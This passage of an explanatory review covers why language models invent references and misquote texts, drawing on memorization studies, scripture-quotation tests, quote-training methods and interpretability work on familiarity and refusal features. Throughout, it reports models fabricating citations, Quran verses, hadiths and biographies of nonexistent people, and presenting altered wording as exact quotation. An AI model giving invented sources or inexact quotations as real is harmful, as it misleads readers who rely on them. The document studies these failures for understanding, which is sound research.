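Models can also mix up famous works that are too similar. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The 2020 article has 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 gave its authors and journal correctly but changed its title to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and its year to 2023. Niimi suspects that the model merged the two papers with surveys of the same topic.

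Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory that settles on whichever stored pattern is closest to its input. If some stored patterns are too similar, the network can instead settle on a mixture that matches none of them. Niimi offers this only as an analogy. If it holds, more training text on a topic won't always improve recall, because it also adds more records that the model can confuse with each other.

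### Model size against the size of the literature

If capacity limits which references a model can recall, larger models should recall more of the obscure ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. Software called SourceVerify scored the accuracy of each of the 8,913 references, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Quality is the product of the two scores and runs from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four authors checked a sample, agreed with the software on 94.4% of ratings, and found no invented reference that it had passed as real.

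The main analysis covers 16 models that use all their parameters for every token. The best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

S is the number of works on the topic, and P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for these coefficients to match the scores. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

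For a model with 10 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 1.48 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −1.87, which gives a quality of 0.13. Ten times as many parameters would raise this to 0.40, while ten times as much literature would raise it only to 0.20. Matching the effect of a tenfold larger model would take about 1,650 times as much literature. But topics differ in size far more than models do. By the formula, going from the smallest topic in the study to the largest helps about as much as making the model 50 times bigger.

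Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and interference. A model learns far more facts than its internal activity has dimensions, so it has to store them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. When it recalls one fact, it also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in a space with 100 dimensions, but by only about 0.01 in one with 10,000. A larger model therefore has less interference, and a fact that came up more often in training has a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than the interference.

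The researchers did not examine the models' internals, and they say this account motivates the formula but does not prove it. The account suggests why models confuse similar papers, since the directions for related papers presumably overlap more than random directions do.

The best evidence that capacity affects recall comes from the real papers that Llama 3.1 got right. Those recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version had a median of 2,419 citations, while those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version had a median of 806. Both versions were presumably trained on much the same text, so the smaller one's training data probably included many of the papers it failed to recall. Niimi's thresholds are therefore unlikely to apply to models much larger or smaller than GPT-4.1.

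The smallest models recall very little and mostly fill in templates. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in the references for all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different years.

### What size and frequency leave out

A formula based on model size and topic frequency explains 60% of the variance in quality (42% from size alone and another 18% from adding topic frequency). Much of the rest seems to depend on how developers train their models. The formula gives models of the same size identical scores, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Even Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from the same developer, scored 0.61 and 0.45. The formula fits better within a single family of models, where it explains 74% to 94% of the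 variance, but each family has only three to six models.

The number of works on a topic is also a crude measure of training data, because it reflects both how much text about the topic a model was probably trained on and how many real papers there are to name. With only 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas, even an expert might struggle to list ten good ones, and a model loses points for papers that are only partly relevant. This could be one reason why DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range of the data, which stops at 405 billion.

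The formula also doesn't account for how long a model reasons before it answers. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) had GPT-5.5 suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without search. At low reasoning effort, 78.3% of the references matched a real publication, compared with 84.8% at high effort. The model and the topics were the same both times, so size and frequency can't explain the difference. But in the tests by Smith and colleagues, the versions of Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored lower with reasoning switched on.

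The gain for GPT-5.5 suggests that a model can hold information that it doesn't express in a quick answer. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, found signs of this in the OLMo 2 family of models. Because the training data is public, the researchers could count exactly how often a name appears in it rather than rely on a substitute such as citations. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, some about things whose names appear only once in the data. Probes of the models' internal activity scored 84% on rare facts, but the models expressed these facts only about half the time. The gap was smaller in larger models.

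This complicates the capacity explanation, since a model may store a rare fact and still fail to produce it. But a probe might detect something other than the fact, and choosing between given answers is much easier than writing out a reference.

### False references in the training data

The biomedical test suggests that models seldom repeat the false references in their training data. It included 50 passages that had been published with a fabricated reference. The titles that models gave for these passages had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fakes, far below the 0.90 that Topaz and colleagues required for a possible match, and only 0.1% of identifiers overlapped.

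This test is weakened by the age of some of the models, which date from 2023 and may have finished training before the fakes appeared in print. Even a model trained on the fakes would probably not recall them, because most presumably appear in just one paper. Niimi's results suggest that even a real reference must appear far more often than that for a model to recall it.

How often each fake reference appears in the training data probably matters more than how many fakes there are. Models are likely to memorize few of the roughly 147,000 hallucinated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for 2025 unless other authors copy them. The most likely fake for models to have memorized may be *Varghese*, the invented case from *Mata v. Avianca*. It has appeared in many news reports and court documents, though usually as an example of a case that does not exist.

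Contaminated papers might still influence later models through the names they cite. Hallucinated references tend to credit prominent researchers, and Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in the same papers also lean towards more productive and more cited authors than the references in comparable papers do. If future models train on these papers, famous names will appear even more often in their training data, and the models may become more likely to attach those names to papers that don't exist.

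## Why exact quotation from memory fails

An exact quotation has to be right at every token, so even a small chance of error per token compounds over a sentence. If a model gives each correct token of a 40-token sentence a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the sentence exactly about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). At 0.97 per token this falls to about 30%, and at 0.90 to about 1.5%.

Facts are easier to get right than exact quotations because a model can state a fact in many ways, and the probabilities of all the correct wordings add up. Suppose 70 different sentences would correctly report Trudeau's view of the trade war, and a model has a 1% chance of writing each one. It will report his view correctly 70% of the time, but it will write any particular one of those sentences only 1% of the time.

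These figures apply when a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token instead, the model will produce the same sentence every time, and the quotation will be exact only if the correct token ranks first at all 40 steps.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculated such probabilities for *The Great Gatsby*. Given the start of one passage, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 0.143 probability, or about one in seven, of continuing it exactly. Choosing the most likely token at every step produced a slightly different text. Versions within five token changes of the original, including the original, had a combined probability of at least 0.716. The model had clearly memorized the passage, but it was about four times as likely to produce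 a near miss as the exact words.

### What a model stores when it memorizes a passage

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how models memorize exact wording by controlling what a model was trained on. They used Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. They made two copies of a model from one saved point in its training, then continued training both on the same data, except that they inserted new passages into the data for one copy. Any real difference between the two copies should therefore come from those passages.

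The passages came from news articles, Wikipedia, research papers, program code and novels, all newer than Pythia's original training data. To measure memorization, the researchers gave the model a short extract and counted how many tokens of the continuation it reproduced before its first mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested how much of a passage a model can memorize from a single exposure. A model learns from a batch of texts at each training step. With the largest batches they tested, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters correctly reproduced at most about 12 tokens on average, and about 5 when the passage's tokens were shuffled into random order. It memorized longer stretches of normal text with smaller batches, but Pythia's original training used batches eight times larger than the largest in this test. They conclude that a model of this size is extremely unlikely to memorize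 an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

Models can still reproduce some passages that occur only once or twice in their training data. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had apparently memorized, and found explanations other than memorization of the rare text. Of these passages, 54% followed a template, such as routine program code, and 21% were variants of more common text. The rest were mostly number sequences and other repeating patterns. One of the variants was a line from Psalm 91, "Thou shalt tread upon the lion and adder", which the model continued correctly into the next verse. That exact string is rare in the data, but the psalm presumably appears many times with different spacing and verse numbers. A version of the model saved before it had trained on the rare text could already produce passages like these, or something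 close to them.

In the main experiments, a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages after 20 appearances than one with 160 million did after 40. Versions saved later in training, which were better at predicting text in general, also memorized more than earlier ones. Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorize than normal ones, so the models seem to rely on the regularities of language even when they reproduce a passage word for word. The volume and page numbers in a citation have few such regularities, which may be one reason GPT-4.1 got them wrong in Niimi's study even for famous papers.

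Huang and colleagues then tested which tokens of a memorized passage depend on the opening that triggers it. While the model was reciting, they replaced its internal activity at one token of the opening with activity from unrelated text. If the next token changed, it depended on that part of the opening. Only some tokens did, and the dependence weakened as the passage went on, so no single part of the opening determined the whole passage. The other tokens often depended on nearby grammar instead. For example, a closing bracket depended on the earlier bracket it matched, and an object depended on its verb.

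The copy that had never seen the inserted passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other copy had memorized, so ordinary language modelling was enough for those. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted internal activity from the other copy into the first. This could make the first copy produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but practically never four in a row.

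Huang and colleagues conclude that a model may store information about only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any other text. They ran most of these tests on a model with 160 million parameters, although the results for the opening also held in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both models are small by current standards.

### From partial memory to misquotation

Huang and colleagues explain how models get a passage right. A natural inference is that the same process also produces misquotations. Suppose a model has seen a speech often enough to learn its subject and some of its distinctive words, but not all of them. When it reaches a word it has not learned, it still has to produce a token, so it produces whatever is likely in that context. It would do the same where the likely word happens to be correct, so a reader sees no break between the recalled words and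 the supplied ones.

If this is right, misquotations should usually be grammatical and keep much of the original meaning but replace unusual words with common ones. A wrong word can also change everything after it, as in Niimi's reconstruction of the invented paper on RFM analysis.

Huang and colleagues altered the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* in various ways and had the 6.9-billion-parameter model continue it. In the original, Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, are proud to say that they are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The model still produced those words when the house number was ten or the street was Oak Street. But when the surname was Kingsley, the couple became "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy", and when the Dursleys were "glad" rather than "proud", they were delighted to have a young man staying with them. Both of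 these continuations are fluent enough to pass for the start of a novel.

### The search for a separate store

If memorized text had its own place in the model, researchers could perhaps check whether a quotation came from there. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found the best candidate for such a place. They compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, had memorized with thousands that it had not. One attention head, a part of the model that draws information from earlier tokens into the current one, stood out. It was in one of the lowest layers and attended mostly to rare, distinctive words.

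Stoehr and colleagues also changed single words in the openings of memorized paragraphs. In one case, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the opening made the model miss 45 of the 50 tokens it had previously got right. The new continuations were mostly grammatical and meaningful, and the researchers describe them as acceptable paraphrases. This fits the inference about misquotation well, but memorized paragraphs were on average harder to disrupt than other text, so a changed word often makes little difference.

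Besides the memorization head, Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorization was spread over several layers and components, so their results don't necessarily contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who found no separate mechanism. The head may have stood out because of the text they chose. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that 54% of the paragraphs in the same data were program code, which is often predictable from what comes before it.

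Dentan and colleagues separate passages that a model can largely guess from their openings, for example because of repetition, from passages that it has to recall. They trained classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns that distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorized text well. Guessed passages relied mainly on the lower layers, where Stoehr and colleagues had found their attention head. Recalled passages relied on the final layers and on links between neighbouring tokens. Dentan and colleagues interpret these short links as the model filling the gaps between the words that the opening triggers, as Huang and colleagues had proposed. Their evidence is indirect because they analysed the classifiers and did not alter Pythia.

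Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for attention heads that GPT-2 XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and switched off 729 of its 1,200. The number of memorized passages it reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions of Wikipedia text improved slightly. When they used a different language test to choose the heads, they got a smaller and different set, and switching it off reduced the number from 5,540 to 1,133. Since removing different sets of heads had a similar effect, they conclude that memorization is distributed.

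A model can therefore lose most of its exact recall and still write fluently, at least by the test the researchers used to choose the heads. The models' confidence in each word may explain why recall is more fragile than fluency. On memorized text, GPT-2 XL's first choice was typically about 2,000 times as likely as its second. Without the 729 heads, it was only about 47 times as likely. On other text, the ratio was low to begin with and hardly changed. Exact recall thus seems to require an unusually strong preference for one word at every step, which ordinary fluent text does not. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

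### Passages that come out slightly wrong

If models store passages only in part, they should reproduce many passages almost correctly but seldom or never exactly. Cooper and colleagues found many such passages. They counted a passage as recallable if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the right 50 tokens when given the previous 50. Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, OLMo 2 32B could recall 1.42% exactly and at least 2.57% with up to five token changes.

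Smaller models can be much further from exact recall. For half of the passages that OLMo 2 7B could recall in some form, the exact text made up less than 0.03% of the combined probability of all close versions. If the model produced a recognisable version of such a passage, that version would almost always be slightly wrong.

Llama 2 70B could recall 4,324 passages from *The Great Gatsby*, but 1,606 of them only in a slightly altered form. For 1,289 of these 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because the researchers let the model choose only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, and at some point the correct token was not among them. The probability of a close version could still be as high as 0.863.

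Many of these errors are trivial. In one typical case, the model put a space after the dash in "money—that", and this version had a probability of 0.777. Other errors involved spelling, punctuation or minor grammar. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some may come from training on several editions of the book, so the model's version might match another printing. The counts therefore overstate how often a reader would object to the quotation.

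Recall also seems to become exact gradually. Larger Llama 2 models could exactly recall many passages that smaller ones could recall only approximately. They also recalled many new passages, but less exactly. Of the combined probability of a passage's close versions, the exact text typically made up 27.5% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 12.9% for passages that first became recallable at 70B. A larger model may therefore quote famous passages more accurately but still misquote many others that it only partly remembers.

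### Tests on scripture and literature

In memorization experiments, a model usually continues a real extract. Users more often ask for a quotation on some subject, which gives the model fewer cues. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of request with the Quran and the hadiths, which are reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did. They asked six models 251 questions about Islam and told the models to cite evidence from both sources. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every quotation as correct or incorrect, checking Quran verses against a standard text and hadiths against the six main collections.

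| Model | Verses quoted | Correct (%) | Hadiths quoted | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.1 | 654 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted for Arabic | 548 | 65.3 | 372 | 38.2 |
| The same Gemma model with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0 | 467 | 63.2 |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.7 | 83 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8 | 564 | 0.5 |

All six models are small, but their results differ widely. ALLaM and Jais were built for Arabic, and their training data probably contained these texts far more often than that of Llama or Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B still produced 564 hadiths, of which only three were correct. All six models did better on the Quran, which is short and has a standard text, than on the hadiths, which fill several large collections and vary more in wording. This fits the idea that exact recall depends on how often a text is repeated in the training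 data.

The scoring was strict, since even a wrong vowel mark made a quotation incorrect. But most of the errors in the test set were more serious than that. The experts supplied the correct text wherever they could, and about two-thirds of the wrong quotations had no correct version because they were fabricated. The difficulty of reproducing exact wording explains why a model might alter a verse, but not why it would invent one.

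A contest for quotation-checking software used the same data. The best system judged 89.8% of the quotations correctly. Repairing the wrong ones was much harder. The best system at this task got 68.2% right, while a program that labelled every wrong quotation as impossible to correct would have scored 67.5%.

Some evidence suggests that models have trouble with precision itself, apart from the difficulty of the subject. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of Islamic law, models invented material in 24% to 64% of answers when they had to attribute a source, and in 50% to 70% on average when they had to list or compare exact legal rules. They invented very little on a harder task that allowed flexible reasoning about legal maxims. However, none of these tasks measures word-for-word quotation, and invented material may be harder to identify in a looser answer.

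Kaiser's *results with responses* gives the full answers of 11 models from 2024 to six questions about the Bible. Five asked for exact text. The sixth described a verse about the earth being filled with knowledge of God's glory and asked where it appears. All 11 models answered the sixth correctly, including Llama 3.1 8B, which failed four of the five questions about wording. The test is very small, but it shows the expected gap between knowing a passage and being able to quote it.

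Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the passage was. Ten of the 11 models correctly quoted John 3:16, perhaps the most famous verse in the Bible, and ten correctly reproduced all of Romans 6, which has about 480 words. Only three got Obadiah 16 right in the New International Version, a modern translation. So models can quote even long passages exactly if the text is common enough.

The wrong answers to Kaiser's questions also show several ways for a quotation to go wrong:

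- **Mixing translations.** Llama 3.3 70B gave John 3:16 with "one and only begotten Son". The modern translation has "one and only Son", and "only begotten Son" is the wording of the King James Version. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the "holy hill" in Obadiah to "holy mountain", which is also the King James wording.
- **Losing the thread.** Asked for a verse from 2 Chronicles, Gemini 1.5 Flash started correctly with the Levites leaving their land for Judah and Jerusalem. In the original, they leave because Jeroboam has cast them out. The model's version ends "for their bread was not found".
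- **Inventing the verse.** For Obadiah 16, Llama 3.1 8B supplied a sentence about the destruction of the people of Tahpanhes. It sounds biblical but has nothing to do with the real verse.

The mixed translations suggest that repetition may help exact recall less when the wording varies. Training on many translations of a verse probably helps a model learn what the verse is about, but it also gives the model several competing ways to continue each phrase. The same could apply to a speech that news reports quote in slightly different forms.

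Estimates of how accurately current models quote the Bible vary widely. According to the Australian Prayer Network's *AI's Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026), the head of the Bible app YouVersion puts the error rate at 15% or more for the best model and as high as 60% for some others. Sanger, in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, calls their quotations "stunningly accurate" and recalls only punctuation slips and one missing clause. Neither source describes its method, and they may count errors differently, since YouVersion's figure includes misplaced commas.

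In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) asked models for the first 100 words of public-domain books and for the text of poems, giving only the title and author. They counted a quotation as successful if more than half of its first 50 words matched the original in the right order. Even by this lenient standard, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 26.5% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 31.0%. Both are small models, and larger ones would presumably do better.

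### Real words from the wrong source

Models can also reproduce a passage accurately and attribute it to the wrong source. When Kaiser asked for Obadiah 16, Llama 3.3 70B gave verse 15 instead, almost word for word. Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question about Lamentations included "My flesh is clothed with worms and clods of dust", a line from Job. ChatGPT made a similar error when it credited Yulia Svyrydenko's phrase to Zelensky.

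These errors suggest that a model's recall of words is partly separate from its recall of their source. The line from Job would fit in Lamentations because both speakers describe their suffering in similar language, and Svyrydenko and Zelensky belong to the same government. A model that predicts likely text could easily attribute a phrase from one such source to the other. This explanation is a guess from a few examples, and no one has traced the process inside a model.

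*Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models notice wrong attributions. It showed them images pairing verses of the Quran with references, about three-quarters of which were wrong, and asked whether each reference was valid. GPT-4o accepted 14.9% of the wrong references, GPT-4.1 accepted 15.9%, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. A small open model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, was confidently wrong about 74.5% of all the images, so it probably accepted nearly every wrong reference. GPT-5.5's result suggests that the best models have largely solved this task for the Quran, but recognising a mismatch is easier than producing the right reference unaided, and few texts are as widely reproduced as the Quran.

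### Attempts to train and prompt better quoting

If a model has memorized reliable text, simply asking for it might help. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to ordinary questions. They measured what share of the 25-character strings in the answer, each about five words long, appear exactly in Wikipedia. Real Wikipedia articles score 99.9%, and documents from a general collection score about 17%.

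Instructions to use or quote Wikipedia made ChatGPT's answers only slightly more verbatim. On a set of real Google queries, its score was 32.8% without any instruction, 34.3% when it was told to answer according to Wikipedia, and 33.8% with a prompt that introduced the answer as a direct quote from Wikipedia. With the direct-quote prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 32.9% to 27.6%. Some other models responded more strongly to the instructions, and in a manual check, answers with higher scores contained fewer hallucinations.

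Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used the same measure to train models, in a method called Quote-Tuning. The model writes several answers to each question, software ranks them by their overlap with Wikipedia, and training then makes the model favour the higher-ranked ones. On the Google queries, this raised Llama 2 7B's score from 34.9% to 54.5%. The original model answered LeBron James when asked who had won the most MVP awards in American basketball. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and wrote that he "has won the award a record six times", a phrase from Wikipedia.

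Picking the best of 32 answers from the model before Quote-Tuning gave a score of 50.4%. The model could therefore already produce much of the memorized wording, and the training mainly made it do so more often. But the score does not measure whether a quotation is accurate. A sentence that joins phrases from several unrelated articles would score well, and the answers do not include the source of each phrase. Quote-Tuning makes a model's text more like Wikipedia, which is different from quoting a named person accurately.

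ParaPO, by contrast, is meant to stop models from copying their training data. Chen, Brahman and colleagues collected passages that a model had memorized, used another model to paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. The share of book extracts that Llama 3.1 8B continued nearly verbatim fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the model's success at quoting books and poems on request fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell much less, from 64.0% to 61.2%.

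A model can therefore lose nearly all its ability to quote while keeping most of its factual knowledge, which supports the idea that recalling exact wording is a separate and more fragile ability. This also suggests that training a model to avoid memorized text, in order to prevent copyright infringement, may have the side effect that it puts paraphrases in quotation marks when users ask for quotations.

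Ordinary post-training did not have this effect. Tulu 3 8B, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded at 28.0% of quotations, slightly more than the base model. Telling it not to copy reduced this to 17.3%, and ParaPO reduced it to 5.5%. The researchers also trained a version with an instruction that switches copying on or off. It succeeded at 27.5% of quotations with copying on and 10.5% with copying off. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the training had changed when the model would produce the wording without erasing it.

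## How a model judges whether it knows an author, a case or a work

A model that remembers only part of a reference or quotation could decline to give it. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on entity recognition, the model's internal judgement that a name is familiar. Researchers have located this judgement in several models, and in one of them they traced a wrong citation to it. Most of this work is about athletes, cities, films and songs, so applying it to papers and court cases requires some inference.

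### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for entity recognition in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They had the models complete sentences about each one, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between. The labels therefore depend on what the model can recall, not on how famous the name is. Some labels are probably wrong, since a model could guess a city's country from the spelling of its name.

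The activity at any one token mixes many features, so the researchers needed a way to separate them. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers at one token, each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction at this token, and b is a constant. An autoencoder is trained to minimise both the error in reconstructing x and the number of directions with a strength above zero. Because of the second goal, only a few directions are active at a time, and each often stands for something recognisable. Google had already released autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2.

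Ferrando and colleagues recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, where earlier studies had found that models gather information about it. They then gave each feature a separation score. For a feature that signals unknown names, the score is:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. For a feature that signals known names, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so a feature that worked only for players would rank low. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the scores levelled off around layer 9 of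 26.

One of the two top features in Gemma 2 2B is active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The other is active on "Michael Joordan", the made-up player Wilson Brown, and the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The words "20", "angry" and "men" are common, so this feature seems to respond to the name as a whole and not just to rare words. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and those for known names less often.

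### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

To test whether these features cause refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the model's activity while it read a question:

x → x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Without any push, it refused to answer some of them. With the unknown-name feature added, it refused nearly all of them, for all four kinds of name. The same push also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model then invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it normally declined to discuss. When the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

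The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reuses a mechanism the base model already has. If so, a base model has a signal for unfamiliar names before anyone trains it to act on that signal.

The same features affect recall. When Gemma answers a question about a name, early attention heads gather information from the name's tokens at its last token. Later heads copy the requested fact from there to the position where the answer begins. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller model, attend much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name feature to an unknown name increased it. When a name registers as unfamiliar, the model may therefore be both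 more likely to refuse and less able to retrieve any facts it does have.

Recognition has less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure that it knew a given name, yes or no, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the known-name feature made only a slight difference.

### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how recognition leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model by replacing some of its parts with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they used the copy to graph which features strengthen or weaken which others. Such a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by changing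 the same features in Haiku itself.

This method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their cases can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often it operates.

Haiku does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, it continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a base model would. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

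In the graph for the chat version, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format in general activate the "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" features further. So in a chat, Haiku refuses by default and can answer only if something suppresses the refusal.

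When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These general features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the known-answer features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

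### Andrej Karpathy and the wrong paper

The researchers then asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of their coauthors. It replied that it could not confidently name one. The "can't answer" features and two features for unknown names were active, but none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features, Haiku made up an answer, and the effect grew as they activated those features more strongly.

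Andrej Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. Asked for one of his papers, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper that other people wrote. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed those known-answer and known-entity features, Haiku refused to answer.

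Their explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model did not confidently know any paper by him. Once it began to answer, a famous paper from his field was a likely continuation.

This citation is corrupted rather than fabricated, though a model could invent a title in the same way. The analysis is also much better at explaining why Haiku answered at all than why it chose this title. Karpathy co-wrote another well-known paper, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", with eleven others. Haiku may have started to recall that title and, after the word "ImageNet", continued with a more famous one. If so, the error resembles the invented paper on RFM analysis that Niimi traced to a half-remembered title, and Haiku knew more about Karpathy's work than the analysis assumes.

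### How well the account holds up

Lindsey and colleagues had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. Switching on the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also used a push about twice the size of the activity they added it to, and its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A push this large could put a model into a state it never reaches on its own.

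In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. An autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones, but making this feature up to 50 times stronger did not make the model refuse more often.

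This experiment used a different layer, different questions and a different way of strengthening the feature from the earlier one. The layer may matter because the two heads that fetch facts, in layers 18 and 20, have already run by layer 22. Still, the result shows that a feature can detect most invented names without influencing refusals.

Detecting an unfamiliar name and refusing to answer seem to be largely separate processes. Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that detects invented names with one that produces refusals, and found a cosine of 0.12 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The cosine was similarly low in three other models, yet Llama 3.2 1B refused to answer questions about every invented name, while Gemma 2 2B made up answers for about 70% of them.

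*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives stronger support for a causal link, in a newer model. Brzezinka asked Google's Gemma-4-12B about Polish athletes and calculated the average difference in its activity between well-known and unfamiliar ones. Adding this difference at one layer changed the refusal rate, and larger additions changed it steadily more. Pushing the activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random pushes of the same size only made its output incoherent.

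Brzezinka applied the push throughout each answer and tested it on the same athletes used to find the direction. The experiment shows that the familiarity direction can control refusals, but Brzezinka notes that it doesn't show the model normally uses the direction that way.

For references, the only evidence on this circuit is still the Karpathy example. No one seems to have repeated the tracing for other references, court cases or quotations. Chen and colleagues, in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trace false citations to specific neurons, but whether a familiar name suppresses a refusal is a different question.

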